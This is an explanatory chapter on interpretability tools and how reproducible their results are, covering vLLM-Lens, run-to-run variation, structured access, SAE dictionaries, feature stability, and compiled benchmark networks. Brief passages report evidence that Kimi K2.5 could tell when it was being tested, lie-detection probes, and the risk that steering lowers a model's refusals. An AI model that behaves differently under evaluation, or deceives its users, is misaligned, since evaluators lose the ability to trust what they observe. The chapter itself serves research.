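A group with its own GPUs may instead find that its interpretability software runs too slowly. Companies and researchers often serve open models with vLLM, an engine that handles many requests at once, but vLLM ordinarily returns only the model's output. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI, released a plug-in called vLLM-Lens that also reads and steers the residual stream. Its developers wanted to study very large models because some behaviours may not appear in small ones. Other researchers had recently found signs that Kimi K2.5, which has a trillion parameters, could tell when it was being tested, but hadn't found the same in smaller models.

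To save time, vLLM packs tokens from different requests into a single pass through the model, so the plug-in has to work out which activations belong to which request. According to Alan Cooney's package page, *vLLM-lens*, the plug-in does this by reading two records that vLLM already keeps: the positions where each request's tokens begin and end, and the requests' identifiers in the same order.

Suppose request A has just arrived with a six-token prompt, while B and C are each processing one newly generated token. vLLM lays the eight tokens end to end, so a layer's activations form an array with eight rows, and the boundaries between requests are 0, 6, 7 and 8. A has rows 0 to 5, B has row 6 and C has row 7. If B's user asked for steering, the plug-in adds the vector only to row 6. On the next pass A also has one new token, so the boundaries become 0, 1, 2 and 3, and B moves to row 1. Using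 the wrong row could be hard to notice, because another request's activations would look just as plausible.

The vLLM-Lens plug-in moves the activations it reads to ordinary memory, compresses them losslessly and returns them once the request has finished. When several GPUs share the work of a layer, they all end up with the same residual stream, so vLLM-Lens reads it from only one GPU but has to apply steering on every one.

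The developers tested the plug-in by generating 1,000 responses with OPT-30B and saving one layer's residual stream for every token.

| Compared with | Speed of vLLM-Lens |
|---|---|
| Hugging Face Transformers | 8.1 times faster |
| NNsight 0.6.3, running on vLLM | 10.6 times faster |
| TransformerLens | 44.8 times faster |
| vLLM without saving activations | about 20% slower |

These figures apply to one task on one cluster, where the developers had tuned vLLM-Lens. They also tried a development version of NNsight, which was as fast as vLLM-Lens on one GPU but took 1.9 times as long on four. NNsight has since reached version 0.8.4, so the figure of 10.6 applies to an old release.

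In tests by Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues, TransformerLens patched Llama-3.1-8B in 0.332 seconds and NNsight took 0.335. TransformerLens is therefore not 45 times slower at every task. The patching test used one small batch, whereas generating 1,000 responses takes many passes, which vLLM is optimised for.

On larger models, the developers ran three lie-detection probes over 371 role-playing conversations. The evaluation took 4 minutes 26 seconds on Kimi K2.5 with 16 GPUs, and 1 minute 58 seconds on Gemma 3 27B with two. So with enough GPUs, researchers can run probes on a trillion-parameter model like Kimi K2.5 almost as routinely as on a small one.

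The plug-in does less than NNsight or TransformerLens. It works only on the residual stream, so the patching experiment on a single attention head would need an extra hook in the source code. The developers say that AI coding agents can add one fairly easily. *vLLM Hook v0* (2026) describes an alternative from IBM with a different range of uses, including a search method that ranks documents by the model's attention to them.

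### Why two runs can disagree

Results from large models are also harder to compare because the same prompt and weights can give slightly different activations from one run to the next, even when nobody has made a mistake.

The cause is rounding. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order of addition affects the total. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, neighbouring numbers just above 256 are 2 apart. Adding 1 to 256 gives 257, which rounds back to 256, and adding another 1 gives 256 again. Adding the two 1s first gives 2, and 256 + 2 is 258. GPU programs usually keep running totals at higher precision, so real discrepancies are much smaller than this, but they can accumulate over the billions of additions a model performs.

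Several ordinary choices change the order of addition:

- **Batching.** GPU programs may divide a sum differently depending on how many tokens they process together. On a shared server, a researcher's numbers can therefore depend on who else is using it.
- **The number of GPUs.** If four GPUs share a layer, each computes part of a sum and the engine then adds the four parts.
- **The inference software.** Hugging Face Transformers and vLLM can use different programs for the same mathematical step, such as attention.

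Lower precision has a larger effect, because it also changes the weights. The vLLM-Lens experiments used GLM-5, which has 745 billion parameters, in an 8-bit format. This takes half the memory of a 16-bit version but rounds each weight. A group that replicates an 8-bit result at 16 bits is therefore studying a slightly different network.

These differences usually shift the logits only a little in a single pass, but they can matter much more when a model generates a long response. Suppose the two leading candidates for the next word have logits of 12.50 and 12.47. Both round to 12.5 in bfloat16, so a tiny discrepancy earlier in the computation can decide which one the model picks, and every later word then depends on that choice. This can happen even at temperature zero, where the model always picks the top-scoring word.

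This affects the common practice of generating text with vLLM and then running it through Hugging Face Transformers to read the activations. The activations come from a slightly different computation than the one that produced the text. A tool that reads them inside vLLM avoids the mismatch.

Researchers can measure the variation by repeating the unpatched run several times under the same conditions as the experiment. In the example with the two capitals, the Italian prompt had a logit difference of −5. If repeated runs give values between −5.02 and −4.98, a patched result of −4.99 is indistinguishable from no effect, while +3 is far outside the noise. For long responses, a second group can reuse the first group's saved text so that both compare activations for the same words. The second group also needs to know the inference engine, the number of GPUs and the software details listed earlier.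 With a remote service, those details include the versions installed on the server.

### Testing claims about Claude from outside

None of these tools helps with closed models such as Claude and Gemini, which outsiders can study only with black-box methods.

Some prominent interpretability findings concern closed models. Anthropic's researchers have published an account of the mechanisms inside Claude 3.5 Haiku. In an April 2026 paper, listed in RSS Parrot's *Transformer Circuits Thread*, they reported representations of emotion concepts in Claude Sonnet 4.5 that causally influence its outputs. Only people with access to the model's internals can test this finding directly.

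Outsiders can look for similar representations in an open model instead. If they find some, and steering along them changes the output in the same way, they have evidence that the phenomenon isn't unique to Claude, which can make Anthropic's claim about Sonnet 4.5 more plausible. Finding none can make the claim less plausible but can't refute it, because the two models differ in size, training data and fine-tuning.

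The methods are easier to check than the findings. In *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, the interpretability company Goodfire tried Anthropic's circuit-tracing method on a mechanism that researchers already understood. Such a test can show whether the method recovers a known answer, but not whether Anthropic's account of Claude 3.5 Haiku is correct. The open circuit maps covered in the next section can't show that either.

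Outsiders can also use the public service to test a claim's predictions about the model's behaviour, which might show that the claim is false but can't confirm it.

### Access without the weights

Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues acknowledge that developers may keep weights secret for business or safety reasons. Bau (2024), in *Creating a Resilient AI Ecosystem with NDIF and NNsight*, illustrates the safety problem with Stability AI's image generator, Stable Diffusion. After the company released the weights, people used the model to make child sexual abuse material. So many people had copied it that the company had no practical way to withdraw it.

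Bau, whose laboratory helped build NDIF, proposes a compromise called structured access. The developer or a trusted host keeps the weights, and researchers submit experiments that read and change activations. A neutral host would also protect the researchers, who may not want to show their data and methods to a competing company.

For a closed model, the host would also have to prevent theft of the weights. NDIF doesn't face this problem with its current models, since anyone can download them elsewhere. Bau suggests limiting how much data users can take out, because most legitimate experiments can run on the server and return very little. A trillion-parameter model at 16-bit precision takes 2,000 gigabytes. If the host let all its users together download 10 gigabytes a day, copying the weights would use the entire allowance for 200 days, and the host would have a good chance of noticing.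 The same limit would rule out experiments that need to export activations in bulk, unless the host let researchers analyze the activations on its machines.

Keeping the weights on a server still leaves some safety concerns. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues warn that access to a model's internals could help people exploit its weaknesses. For example, someone who can steer a model might make it less likely to refuse dangerous requests. The host can at least cut off a user who does this, which isn't possible once the weights have been released.

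Under Bau's plan for structured access, outside researchers could check findings on a closed model only while the host kept the exact version originally studied. Bau counts automatic model updates as an advantage, because a host could fix a newly discovered risk for everyone at once. But if an update replaced the old version, nobody outside could rerun experiments on it.

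## Published dictionaries of features and circuit maps

Training a sparse autoencoder (SAE) for a large model takes a lot of compute, but using one takes little, so a few companies have trained SAEs for every layer of their own open models and published them. A published dictionary lets one group look up the exact feature that another group described. It is less clear whether that feature is part of the model or only a product of one SAE training run.

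### Splitting an activation into features

A single neuron in a language model often responds to several unrelated things, probably because the model has to represent more concepts than it has neurons. An SAE tries to separate the meanings by drawing on a much longer list of directions. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, give the standard equations, which in simplified notation are:

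f = σ(Ex + b)

x̂ = Df + c

The encoder (E and b) turns the activation x into f, a list with one number per feature. The function σ sets most of these numbers to zero. The decoder (D and c) then rebuilds an approximation of the activation, x̂. Each column of D is the direction of one feature, and the decoder adds up the columns in the proportions given by f. Training adjusts all four sets of numbers to reduce the loss

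L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f‖₀

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. In the second, ‖f‖₀ is the number of active (nonzero) features, and λ is the penalty for each one.

McDougall and colleagues mainly use JumpReLU as σ. It leaves numbers above a threshold θ unchanged and sets the rest to zero. Training sets a separate θ for each feature. Other designs keep f sparse in different ways. TopK keeps only the k largest numbers. The earliest SAEs used ReLU, which sets negative numbers to zero, with a penalty on the sum of the activations (an L1 penalty) instead of the number of nonzero activations.

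Suppose an activation has two numbers, (1.2, 1.7), and the dictionary has three features. All biases are zero, every threshold is 1.8, and the encoder scores each feature by the dot product of the feature's direction and the activation.

| Feature | Direction | Score | After the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 1.20 | 0 |
| B | (0, 1) | 1.70 | 0 |
| C | (0.6, 0.8) | 2.08 | 2.08 |

Only C is active, so the reconstruction is 2.08 × (0.6, 0.8), or about (1.25, 1.66). The squared error is 0.0036, and with λ at 0.1 the total loss is 0.1036. A and B together could reconstruct the activation perfectly, but the penalty for two active features would bring the total loss to 0.2. Training therefore favours C if activations like this one are common.

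JumpReLU also keeps C at its full value of 2.08. An ordinary ReLU would need a bias of −1.8 on every feature to zero out the same features, which would reduce C to 0.28.

The loss has terms for accuracy and sparsity but none for meaning, so researchers label the features afterwards from the texts that activate them most strongly, often with a language model's help. They measure accuracy by the share of the activations' variance that the dictionary explains. They also substitute x̂ for x in the model and check how much worse its predictions become. McDougall and colleagues note that researchers have no agreed measure of a good SAE.

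### From transcoders to attribution graphs

An SAE describes what an activation contains at one point in the model, but not how the model computed it. A transcoder uses the same equations but is trained to predict an MLP's output from its input, so its features approximate the MLP's computation. A skip transcoder adds a linear map from input to output, which leaves the features to capture the nonlinear part. In a cross-layer transcoder, a feature in one layer can also contribute to the output of every later MLP.

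Transcoders let researchers calculate how much one feature contributes to another. Each active feature adds its direction to the residual stream, which the encoders of later layers read. If a researcher fixes the attention patterns and the normalisation divisors at their values for one prompt, everything between two features is linear. Suppose an early feature has an activation of 3 and writes in the direction (0.5, 1), and a later feature's encoder weights are (2, −0.5). The dot product is 0.5. Ignoring normalisation and any route through attention heads, the early feature therefore adds 3 × 0.5 = 1.5 to the later feature's score. If that score is 2, the early feature supplied three quarters of it.

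An attribution graph maps all these contributions for one prompt. Anthropic's open library for making them is the subject of Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025), in *circuit-tracer*. It works as follows:

1. The library runs the model and records which features are active. It also picks the most likely next tokens, up to ten of them, stopping earlier if they cover 95% of the probability.
2. For each chosen token and feature, it works backwards to find the direct contribution of everything earlier in the model.
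3. It adds "error nodes" for the difference between each MLP's true output and the transcoder's version.
4. It removes the nodes and connections with little influence, because the full graph is too dense to read.
5. The researcher groups and labels the remaining features, then sets some of them to new values and reruns the model to see whether the output changes as the graph predicts.

In one example, Hanna and colleagues trace how Gemma 2 2B continues "The keys on the cabinet". One feature in their graph seems to activate at the end of plural subjects. Their library handles models of up to 14 billion parameters, whereas earlier open tools handled at most 2 billion.

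The error nodes represent the parts of the model's computation that the transcoders fail to reproduce. If much of the influence comes from these nodes, the graph may be missing an important mechanism. The graph also takes the attention patterns as given, so it doesn't show why a head attended to one word and not another. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) therefore describes the graphs as a partial account of the model's steps.

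HeadVis, another Anthropic tool, displays the texts on which an attention head attends most strongly and the tokens it connects (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, *HeadVis*, 2026). It can also break an attention score down into pairs of features, one at each token. Luger and colleagues used it on a head in Claude 3.5 Haiku that earlier work had linked to measuring the width of a line of text. On ordinary text, the head also attended between the two tokens of a year, such as "1" and "776", and between the pieces of a long word, such as "interpret" and "ability". When they varied the year in a fixed prompt, the head attended strongly only for 1000 to 1986, a limit that neither the displays nor the feature pairs had revealed. Two groups studying this head with different prompts could easily have described its function differently and both been correct.

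Anthropic released the part of HeadVis that runs in a browser, with a specification for the rest. Users have to build their own server for the feature calculations, and the release omits the option to enter a new sentence. Anthropic's *headvis* is reference code that the company doesn't maintain. A hosted demo includes some attention heads from Claude 3.5 Haiku, a closed model, but outsiders can browse only the results that Anthropic computed in advance. Neuronpedia's *HeadVis, plus NLA Contributions and more SAEs* offers the same kind of display for more than 36,000 heads in 37 models.

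### What the published suites contain

A shared dictionary can save other researchers a lot of work. To build the original Gemma Scope, released in 2024 for the Gemma 2 models, Lieberum and colleagues at Google DeepMind stored about 20 pebibytes of activations and used more than 20% of GPT-3's training compute. *Gemma Scope 2* (2025) reports about 110 petabytes of data, roughly five times as much, and more than a trillion trained parameters. The company believed Gemma Scope 2 was the largest open release of interpretability tools by any AI lab.

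In May 2026 Alibaba's Qwen Team published *Qwen-Scope* (2026), which covers somewhat larger models but offers fewer kinds of dictionary.

| | Gemma Scope 2 | Qwen-Scope |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Gemma 3 in five sizes, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters | Seven Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models, from 1.7 to 35 billion parameters |
| Versions | Base and chat versions of each | Six base models and one chat model |
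| Dictionaries | SAEs, transcoders and multi-layer dictionaries | SAEs |
| Location of SAEs | Attention output, MLP output and residual stream of every layer | Residual stream of every layer |
| Features per dictionary | About 16,000 to 1 million | About 32,000 to 128,000 |
| Active features per token | About 10 to 150 | 50 or 100 |

Gemma Scope 2 includes full cross-layer transcoders only for the two smallest models, because training them takes so much compute. Qwen-Scope includes two mixture-of-experts models, a design that many of the strongest open models use. Outsiders can run its SAEs but can't retrain them exactly, because the Qwen Team trained them on in-house text.

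SAELens is a library for training and using SAEs. It belongs to the same organisation as Neuronpedia, a website where people can look up features without running any code. Neuronpedia has pages for more than 64 million features from Gemma 3 models. Since June 2025 it has also generated attribution graphs on demand (Lin, 2025, *Circuit Tracer + New Auto-Interp Method*).

These resources let researchers start on their own questions without training a dictionary first. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026), for instance, used transcoders, each with 163,840 features, that Hanna and colleagues had already trained for Qwen3 models. Published dictionaries also make claims more precise. "Feature 3829 in layer 8" of a named dictionary refers to one fixed set of numbers that anyone can download, so a second group doesn't have to guess what the first group meant by "the plural feature".

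### Whether another training run finds the same features

The weights of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) start as random numbers set by a seed. If the features are properties of the language model, an SAE trained with a different seed should find the same ones.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 TopK SAEs on activations from layer 7 of GPT-2. All were trained on the same data in the same order and differed only in their starting weights. Each had 16,384 features, with 64 active per token. Two features counted as the same if the cosine similarity of their directions was at least 0.7, where 1 means identical directions and 0 means perpendicular ones.

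About 52% of the features were stable, meaning they reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs. About 10% were unstable, meaning they reappeared in at most 5%. More training helped only up to a point, and about 8% were still unstable after 10 billion tokens.

Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many unstable features as stable ones, because unstable features are active less often, but removing the stable ones still damaged the reconstruction far more. The unstable features also tended to track the surface form of the text. The word "substring" appeared in the automatic labels of 38.9% of them, compared with 11.3% of the stable ones.

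The directions of the unstable features were still concentrated in a smaller part of the activation space, called a subspace, that was much the same from run to run. Similarly, two people could use different pairs of arrows to describe every position on the same flat map, one pair pointing north and east, the other north-east and south-east.

Gerasimov and colleagues tested whether a shared subspace could make features unstable, using artificial activations made from 100 known directions in a 32-dimensional space. Eighty directions were unrestricted and 20 lay in a single plane. SAEs trained with different seeds recovered the 80 almost perfectly, but features for the other 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time. This shows that a shared subspace is enough to cause instability, although real models may have other causes. It also suggests that some claims should be about subspaces rather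 than individual features. For example, the claim that GPT-2 represents a kind of information somewhere in a particular plane might replicate in a new SAE even if the claim that feature 812 represents it doesn't.

The SAE's design makes a large difference. The older ReLU design with an L1 penalty had almost no unstable features (0.3%) but explained only 83% of the variance, compared with 89% for TopK at about the same sparsity.

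Researchers often report the features whose removal harms the model most, and these can be the least reproducible. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, ranked features this way in ten language models. In five of them, including GPT-2 and Qwen-2.5-7B, an average of 43.5 to 48 of the top 50 features had no match in a run with another seed. A random choice of 50 would have left 19 to 27 unmatched. The problem is mostly confined to the very top of the ranking, which may explain the apparent conflict with Gerasimov and colleagues. Delisle and Tan found that, across whole dictionaries, more important features were slightly more reproducible.

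They trace the problem to massive activations, which are enormous values that many models produce at a few tokens. Because of these values, a single direction accounts for 70% to 99.9% of the variance in the models' middle layers. Suppose this direction is (1, 0) and the SAE has to rebuild the activation (100, 0). One run might learn a feature that points along (1, 0). Another might learn two features, (0.8, 0.6) and (0.8, −0.6), each with an activation of 62.5:

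(50, 37.5) + (50, −37.5) = (100, 0)

TopK limits the number of active features but not their size, so it allows both solutions if they fit within the limit. If a researcher removes one feature of the pair, the result is (50, −37.5). Because the unwanted −37.5 is no longer cancelled out, the model's predictions get worse and the removed feature looks very important. When Delisle and Tan added a penalty on activation size in GPT-2, the share of top-50 features with a match rose from 6.4% to 94.9%.

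Another remedy is to remove the dominant direction before training and add it back to the reconstruction afterwards. This raised the matching rate in the affected models from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%. For an existing dictionary, a researcher can leave features partly aligned with the dominant direction out of the ranking. Between 77.5% and 96% of the new top 50 features then had a match.

The amount of training data matters too. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared SAEs trained on 5, 25 and 50 million tokens with a reference trained on 500 million. They required each feature to have its own partner in the reference, with a similarity above 0.7 for both the encoder and the decoder. In Gemma 2 2B, with a variant of TopK, 2.2% of features passed at 5 million tokens, 16.9% at 25 million and 28.9% at 50 million. Reconstruction was already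 close to the reference at 25 million. Good reconstruction is therefore poor evidence that an SAE has settled on its features. (Even two full-sized runs wouldn't match completely, so 100% isn't the right yardstick for these figures.)

A looser test can overstate the agreement. At 5 million tokens, the encoder and the decoder independently picked the same partner for 66.6% of the features. But one medium-similarity pair from a ReLU SAE also passed this test, even though one feature's label was about cancer and other medical topics and the other's was about mathematical expressions and code.

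Transcoders show a similar pattern, and many of their stable features are copies of the model's own neurons. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, examined 13 published transcoders. They counted a feature as a copy if what it reads and what it writes both closely matched a single neuron. In the later layers, copies made up around half of all feature activity. They then trained pairs of TopK transcoders with different seeds on one layer of Gemma 3 4B. Of about 32,000 features, 9,800 recurred in the second run, and 7,600 of those were copies of neurons. Making the dictionary about 30 times larger, with a million features, little more than doubled the number that recurred, to 22,000.

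The remaining features in these transcoders often stayed close to their random starting directions and contributed little to matching how the MLP's output responds to small changes in its input. A transcoder can therefore predict the right output without computing it the way the model does, so an attribution graph may not describe the model's own steps. The result depends on the training method. In a JumpReLU transcoder, most active features did move away from their starting directions, and some features that weren't copies of neurons recurred across seeds.

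Neurons make replication easier because they come with the model and don't depend on anyone's random seed. But transcoders can detect some things that neurons don't. Shabalin and Piotrowski searched for the best detector of each of 1,500 two-word phrases. The text that most strongly activated the chosen transcoder feature contained the right phrase 75.6% of the time, compared with close to zero for neurons.

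### When everyone uses the same dictionary

Two groups that use the same published dictionary will find the same features, even if those features would not reappear if the dictionary were retrained. Suppose one group reports that a feature in Gemma Scope 2 detects fraudulent emails, and another confirms it with new emails and its own code. The second group has tested whether the label fits the feature, but not whether the feature would exist in another dictionary, because both results rest on one training run of the dictionary. If dozens of papers do the same, a chance result of that run can be mistaken for a well-replicated fact about Gemma.

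Users can also inherit errors that don't show up in the usual accuracy figures. Delisle and Tan's own SAEs for Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96% of the variance overall but left 33% unexplained outside the dominant direction. They checked published dictionaries for the same problem. In Gemma Scope 2, the typical unexplained share was about 2.1 times as high outside the dominant direction as it was overall. In the original Gemma Scope, the two shares were almost equal.

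For Qwen-Scope the ratio was about 99, but it fell to about 1.03 when Delisle and Tan first discarded extreme activations, as the Qwen Team did in training. The Qwen Team didn't specify its cutoff, but all three plausible cutoffs that Delisle and Tan tried gave about the same ratio. Two groups could therefore get very different error figures from the same SAE if only one of them filtered the data.

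Dictionaries in the same suite aren't fully independent. McDougall and colleagues initialized the SAEs for Gemma 3's chat models from those for the base models, and the multi-layer dictionaries from single-layer ones. In one multi-layer dictionary they tracked, the features stayed fairly similar to their starting points. Finding the same feature in a base model's SAE and a chat model's SAE is therefore weaker evidence than finding it in two SAEs that started from different random weights.

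For selected layers, Gemma Scope 2 includes extra dictionaries trained with other random seeds, at one combination of size and sparsity. Before building a theory on a feature, a researcher can look for a match in these dictionaries and repeat the main intervention with the matching feature. If there is no match, the researcher can still test whether the wider subspace has the claimed effect.

Publishers could also build dictionaries from several runs. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the features of independently trained SAEs, removed near-duplicates, and kept the ones that reappeared most often. After brief further training, the new dictionary explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary one and contained far fewer unstable features. This method requires several training runs instead of one, which would take a lot of extra compute for a suite as large as Gemma Scope 2.

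### Simpler methods and the case for dictionaries

SAEs often do worse than simpler methods when researchers already know what they are looking for. Shabalin and Piotrowski report that Kantamneni and colleagues (2025) found no advantage for SAE-based probes over standard ones on 113 yes-or-no classification tasks. Shabalin and Piotrowski extended the test to transcoders and found that raw neurons did at least as well in all eight cases.

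Sparse autoencoder (SAE) features also did worse than a simpler method in a test of steering. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), who survey 138 studies in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, highlight this test, which tried to make Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answer in a chosen language. The simpler method subtracts the model's average activation on other languages from its average on the target language, then steers with the difference. It scored 84.5 on a measure that combined using the right language with giving a relevant answer. The same procedure applied to SAE features scored 42.3. The gap is large enough to take seriously, although the two methods steered at different layers (20 and 25), so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the SAE.

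The problem with massive activations may explain some of the weak results. Delisle and Tan tried to switch a model's preference between "is" and "are" by changing five features chosen from the 50 most important. This never worked in GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B or Qwen-2.5-7B with the usual ranking, but with the corrected ranking it worked 9%, 32% and 4% of the time, respectively. That improvement would not persuade many people to give up simpler steering methods. On ordinary classification tasks, training without the dominant direction changed average accuracy by less than one percentage point.

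Defenders of SAEs reply that these tests use the wrong task. To train a probe or compute a steering vector, a researcher has to choose a concept and collect examples of it. A dictionary can reveal concepts that nobody thought to look for, an argument Lamsiyah and colleagues take from Peng and colleagues (2025). For example, *Qwen-Scope* describes a model that began mixing Chinese into its answer to an English prompt. The Qwen Team ranked the SAE features by how active they were on the bad answer, found one for Chinese text near the top, and suppressed it. The answer then stayed in English. The same report uses SAE features to compare benchmarks and choose training data. The language example is a single case, however, and someone who had noticed the Chinese text could have built an ordinary steering vector against it.

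McDougall and colleagues are now less interested in inventing new SAE designs and more interested in using SAEs to trace large circuits and debug strange behaviour. Their list of open problems includes finding practical tasks on which to compare SAEs with simple baselines.

The argument from discovery is reasonable, and it also makes unstable features less of a problem, because a researcher can test a hypothesis suggested by a feature with patching or a steering vector that doesn't use the dictionary. Auditing experiments on models with hidden behaviours have begun to test whether SAEs help people discover things. It is harder to measure what a dictionary misses, because nobody has a complete list of the features in a real language model. Neuronpedia reports that SAELens has added a benchmark for this purpose, SynthSAEBench, which uses artificial data made from about 16,000 known features.

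## Small models built to contain a known algorithm

Researchers can test a dictionary on artificial data with known features, but to test a claimed circuit they need a whole network whose algorithm they already know. They can write the algorithm as a program and convert it into weights, or train a network until its internal steps match the program's. OpenAI has instead trained networks with no planned circuit, keeping the connections few so that people can trace them more easily.

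### Compiling a program into weights

*Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) describes a compiler that turns short programs into transformers. The programs are written in RASP, a language whose operations correspond to parts of a transformer. An elementwise operation changes the value at each token separately, as an MLP does. A "select" operation determines which tokens each token attends to, and an "aggregate" operation averages a value over those tokens. Together, the two operations function as an attention head.

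The main example computes, at each position, what fraction of the tokens so far are "x":

```python
is_x = (tokens == "x")
prevs = select(indices, indices, <=)
frac_prevs = aggregate(prevs, is_x)
```

Tracr compiles this into a network with two attention layers and two MLPs. The residual stream has 14 numbers per token. Twelve of them hold the input, such as the token's identity and position, and the other two hold `is_x` and `frac_prevs`. Given "x a c x", the network works as follows:

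1. The first attention layer does nothing. It is there only because Tracr's networks always start with attention.
2. The first MLP looks up each token and writes 1 to `is_x` if the token is "x".
3. The head in the second attention layer spreads its attention equally over the current token and all earlier ones. It reads `is_x` from each and writes the average to `frac_prevs`.
4. The second MLP does nothing, and the output layer reads `frac_prevs`.

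| | x | a | c | x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `is_x` | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Attention to each token so far | 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/4 |
| `frac_prevs` | 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

A researcher who has the program can predict the result of a patching experiment exactly. Suppose the researcher runs "a a c x" and copies the first MLP's output at the first token into the original run. `is_x` becomes 0, 0, 0, 1, so the network should output 0, 0, 0, 1/4. An interpretability method that attributes the change to the second MLP is wrong.

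Compiled weights look very different from trained ones. Apart from idle layers like the two above, the network contains only the components the program needs, as *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) points out. Most of its weights are zero, because Tracr reserves separate dimensions of the residual stream for each variable throughout the network, even in layers that don't use it. Trained models probably pack many features into overlapping directions. In a Tracr model, anyone can find `is_x` by looking at one number, and an interpretability method that relied on this separation would do well on Tracr models and badly elsewhere.

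The computation is unusual too. A RASP selector either includes a token or leaves it out, whereas trained heads often spread their attention unevenly. RASP programs also give definite answers, while circuits in language models often just make some words more or less likely. (Researchers have also tried going in the other direction, from a trained transformer to a program. *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (2026) uses a dialect with graded attention for this.)

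Lindner and colleagues tried to make compiled models more realistic by training a matrix that squeezes the residual stream into fewer dimensions. The token-counting model still worked with 6 dimensions instead of 14. But a compressed model that sorted numbers got almost every answer right while its layers' outputs had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.8 to those of the uncompressed model. The uncompressed model used a separate dimension for each possible target position, while the compressed model seemed to store the position as the size of a single number. The program therefore no longer described the network exactly.

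### Training a network to match a program

To build a known algorithm into a network, a training method has to check the network's internal steps as well as its answers. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2021) do this with activation patching in *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks*. They decide in advance which part of the network should hold each variable in the algorithm. They then replace that part's activation with its value from another input, make the same replacement in the algorithm, and train the network to give the algorithm's new answer.

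Their smallest example is a network that should output "true" only if inputs a and b are both true. With true as 1 and false as 0, it computes

first node = 0.45a + 0.05b

second node = 0.05a + 0.5b

and outputs "true" if the two nodes add up to more than 1. This gives the right answer for all four inputs. In the program, the first variable is a and the second is b. Now run the network with only b true, but take the first node's value from a run with only a true. Both variables in the program are now true, so the answer should be "true". The nodes hold 0.45 and 0.5, which add up to 0.95, so the network outputs "false".

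There are 32 possible swaps, one for each variable and each ordered pair of inputs. The network failed 6 of them, so its interchange intervention accuracy was 81.25%. A single training update on one swap raised the accuracy to 100% without changing any of the network's ordinary answers.

This method never tests the parts of the network that have no assigned variable. Suppose a network should compute 3x + 2, and the chosen node does so. Two other nodes could add x and subtract x, which cancel out. Every answer would be right and every swap of the chosen node would work, but swapping either of the other two would change the output.

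Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *InterpBench*, add a penalty for this. Let P be the program and N the network, and let b be an input with correct answer y. "V from s" means that the variable V takes the value it has on another input, s. The loss is

L = w₁D(P(b, V from s), N(b, C from s)) + w₂D(y, N(b, U from s)) + w₃D(y, N(b))

where D measures the difference between two outputs.

- **The matching term** compares the program and the network after the same swap. C is the component assigned to V.
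- **The strictness term** swaps U, a component outside the circuit. The correct answer is still y, so the network loses points if the swap changes its output.
- **The behaviour term** checks the network's answer with no swap at all.

The weights w₁ and w₃ are 1, and w₂ ranges from 0.4 to 10 depending on the task. For the 16 main models based on Tracr programs, Gupta and colleagues updated the network on each term in turn. For 69 models added later, they updated it on the sum of the terms. They also swapped a random half of the outside components at once, because a network trained on single swaps can learn to use some of these components as backups for others.

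InterpBench contains 86 small transformers. Eighty-five implement Tracr programs. GPT-4 wrote 26 of these programs, and the other 59 come from TracrBench, an earlier collection. They include the token counter above, a program that reverses a sequence, and one that flags spam by keywords. The remaining model completes sentences such as "John and Mary went to the shop, and John gave a drink to" with the name that appeared only once. It implements a simplified version of a circuit that other researchers had proposed for GPT-2. *MIB* (2025), a broader benchmark, includes a similar model.

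InterpBench's trained weights look much more natural than Tracr's. For the token counter, Gupta and colleagues compared each model's weight distribution with that of a network trained only to give the right answers. The KL divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions, was 6.87 for the Tracr model and 0.16 for the InterpBench model.

But the training enforces the circuit only under the kind of swap it used, which replaces a component's activations with those from another input. When Gupta and colleagues made such swaps, components outside the circuit almost never affected the main models' answers. Setting those components to zero usually had no effect either, but in a model that compares the numbers of opening and closing brackets, zeroing a typical outside component changed 75% of the answers. Many researchers consider zeroing unreliable because a component may never output zero in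 normal use. The strictness term also lets outside components add a constant to the output, and zeroing them removes that constant.

Replacing all the outside components at once with their average activations reduced accuracy even more. The token counter then got none of its answers right to within 0.05, and only 84% to within 0.25, a large error for a fraction between 0 and 1. A circuit-finding method that flags some of these components may therefore be right that they affect the output, even though the benchmark counts this as a mistake.

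Building a known circuit into a model doesn't always work, either. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) applied the same training to 30 more candidates from TracrBench and kept only the 8 that passed its reconstruction check.

### Scoring a recovered circuit

A circuit-finding method scores each connection in the network and keeps those above some threshold. When the true circuit is known, researchers can count the method's mistakes. For example, in an invented version of the token counter with one MLP, a head A that does the averaging, and a spare head B, the true circuit has four of the nine possible connections.

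| Connection | In the true circuit? | Method's score | Kept at a threshold of 0.5? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input → MLP | Yes | 0.90 | Yes |
| MLP → head A | Yes | 0.80 | Yes |
| Head A → output | Yes | 0.70 | Yes |
| Head B → output | No | 0.60 | Yes |
| MLP → head B | No | 0.40 | No |
| Input → head A | Yes | 0.30 | No |
| MLP → output | No | 0.20 | No |
| Input → head B | No | 0.10 | No |
| Input → output | No | 0.05 | No |

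The method keeps three of the four true connections, so its true-positive rate is 75%. It also keeps one of the five false ones, so its false-positive rate is 20%. The true connection it misses carries information to head A about which tokens came earlier. Lowering the threshold to 0.25 recovers this connection but adds a second false one, which raises the true-positive rate to 100% and the false-positive rate to 40%.

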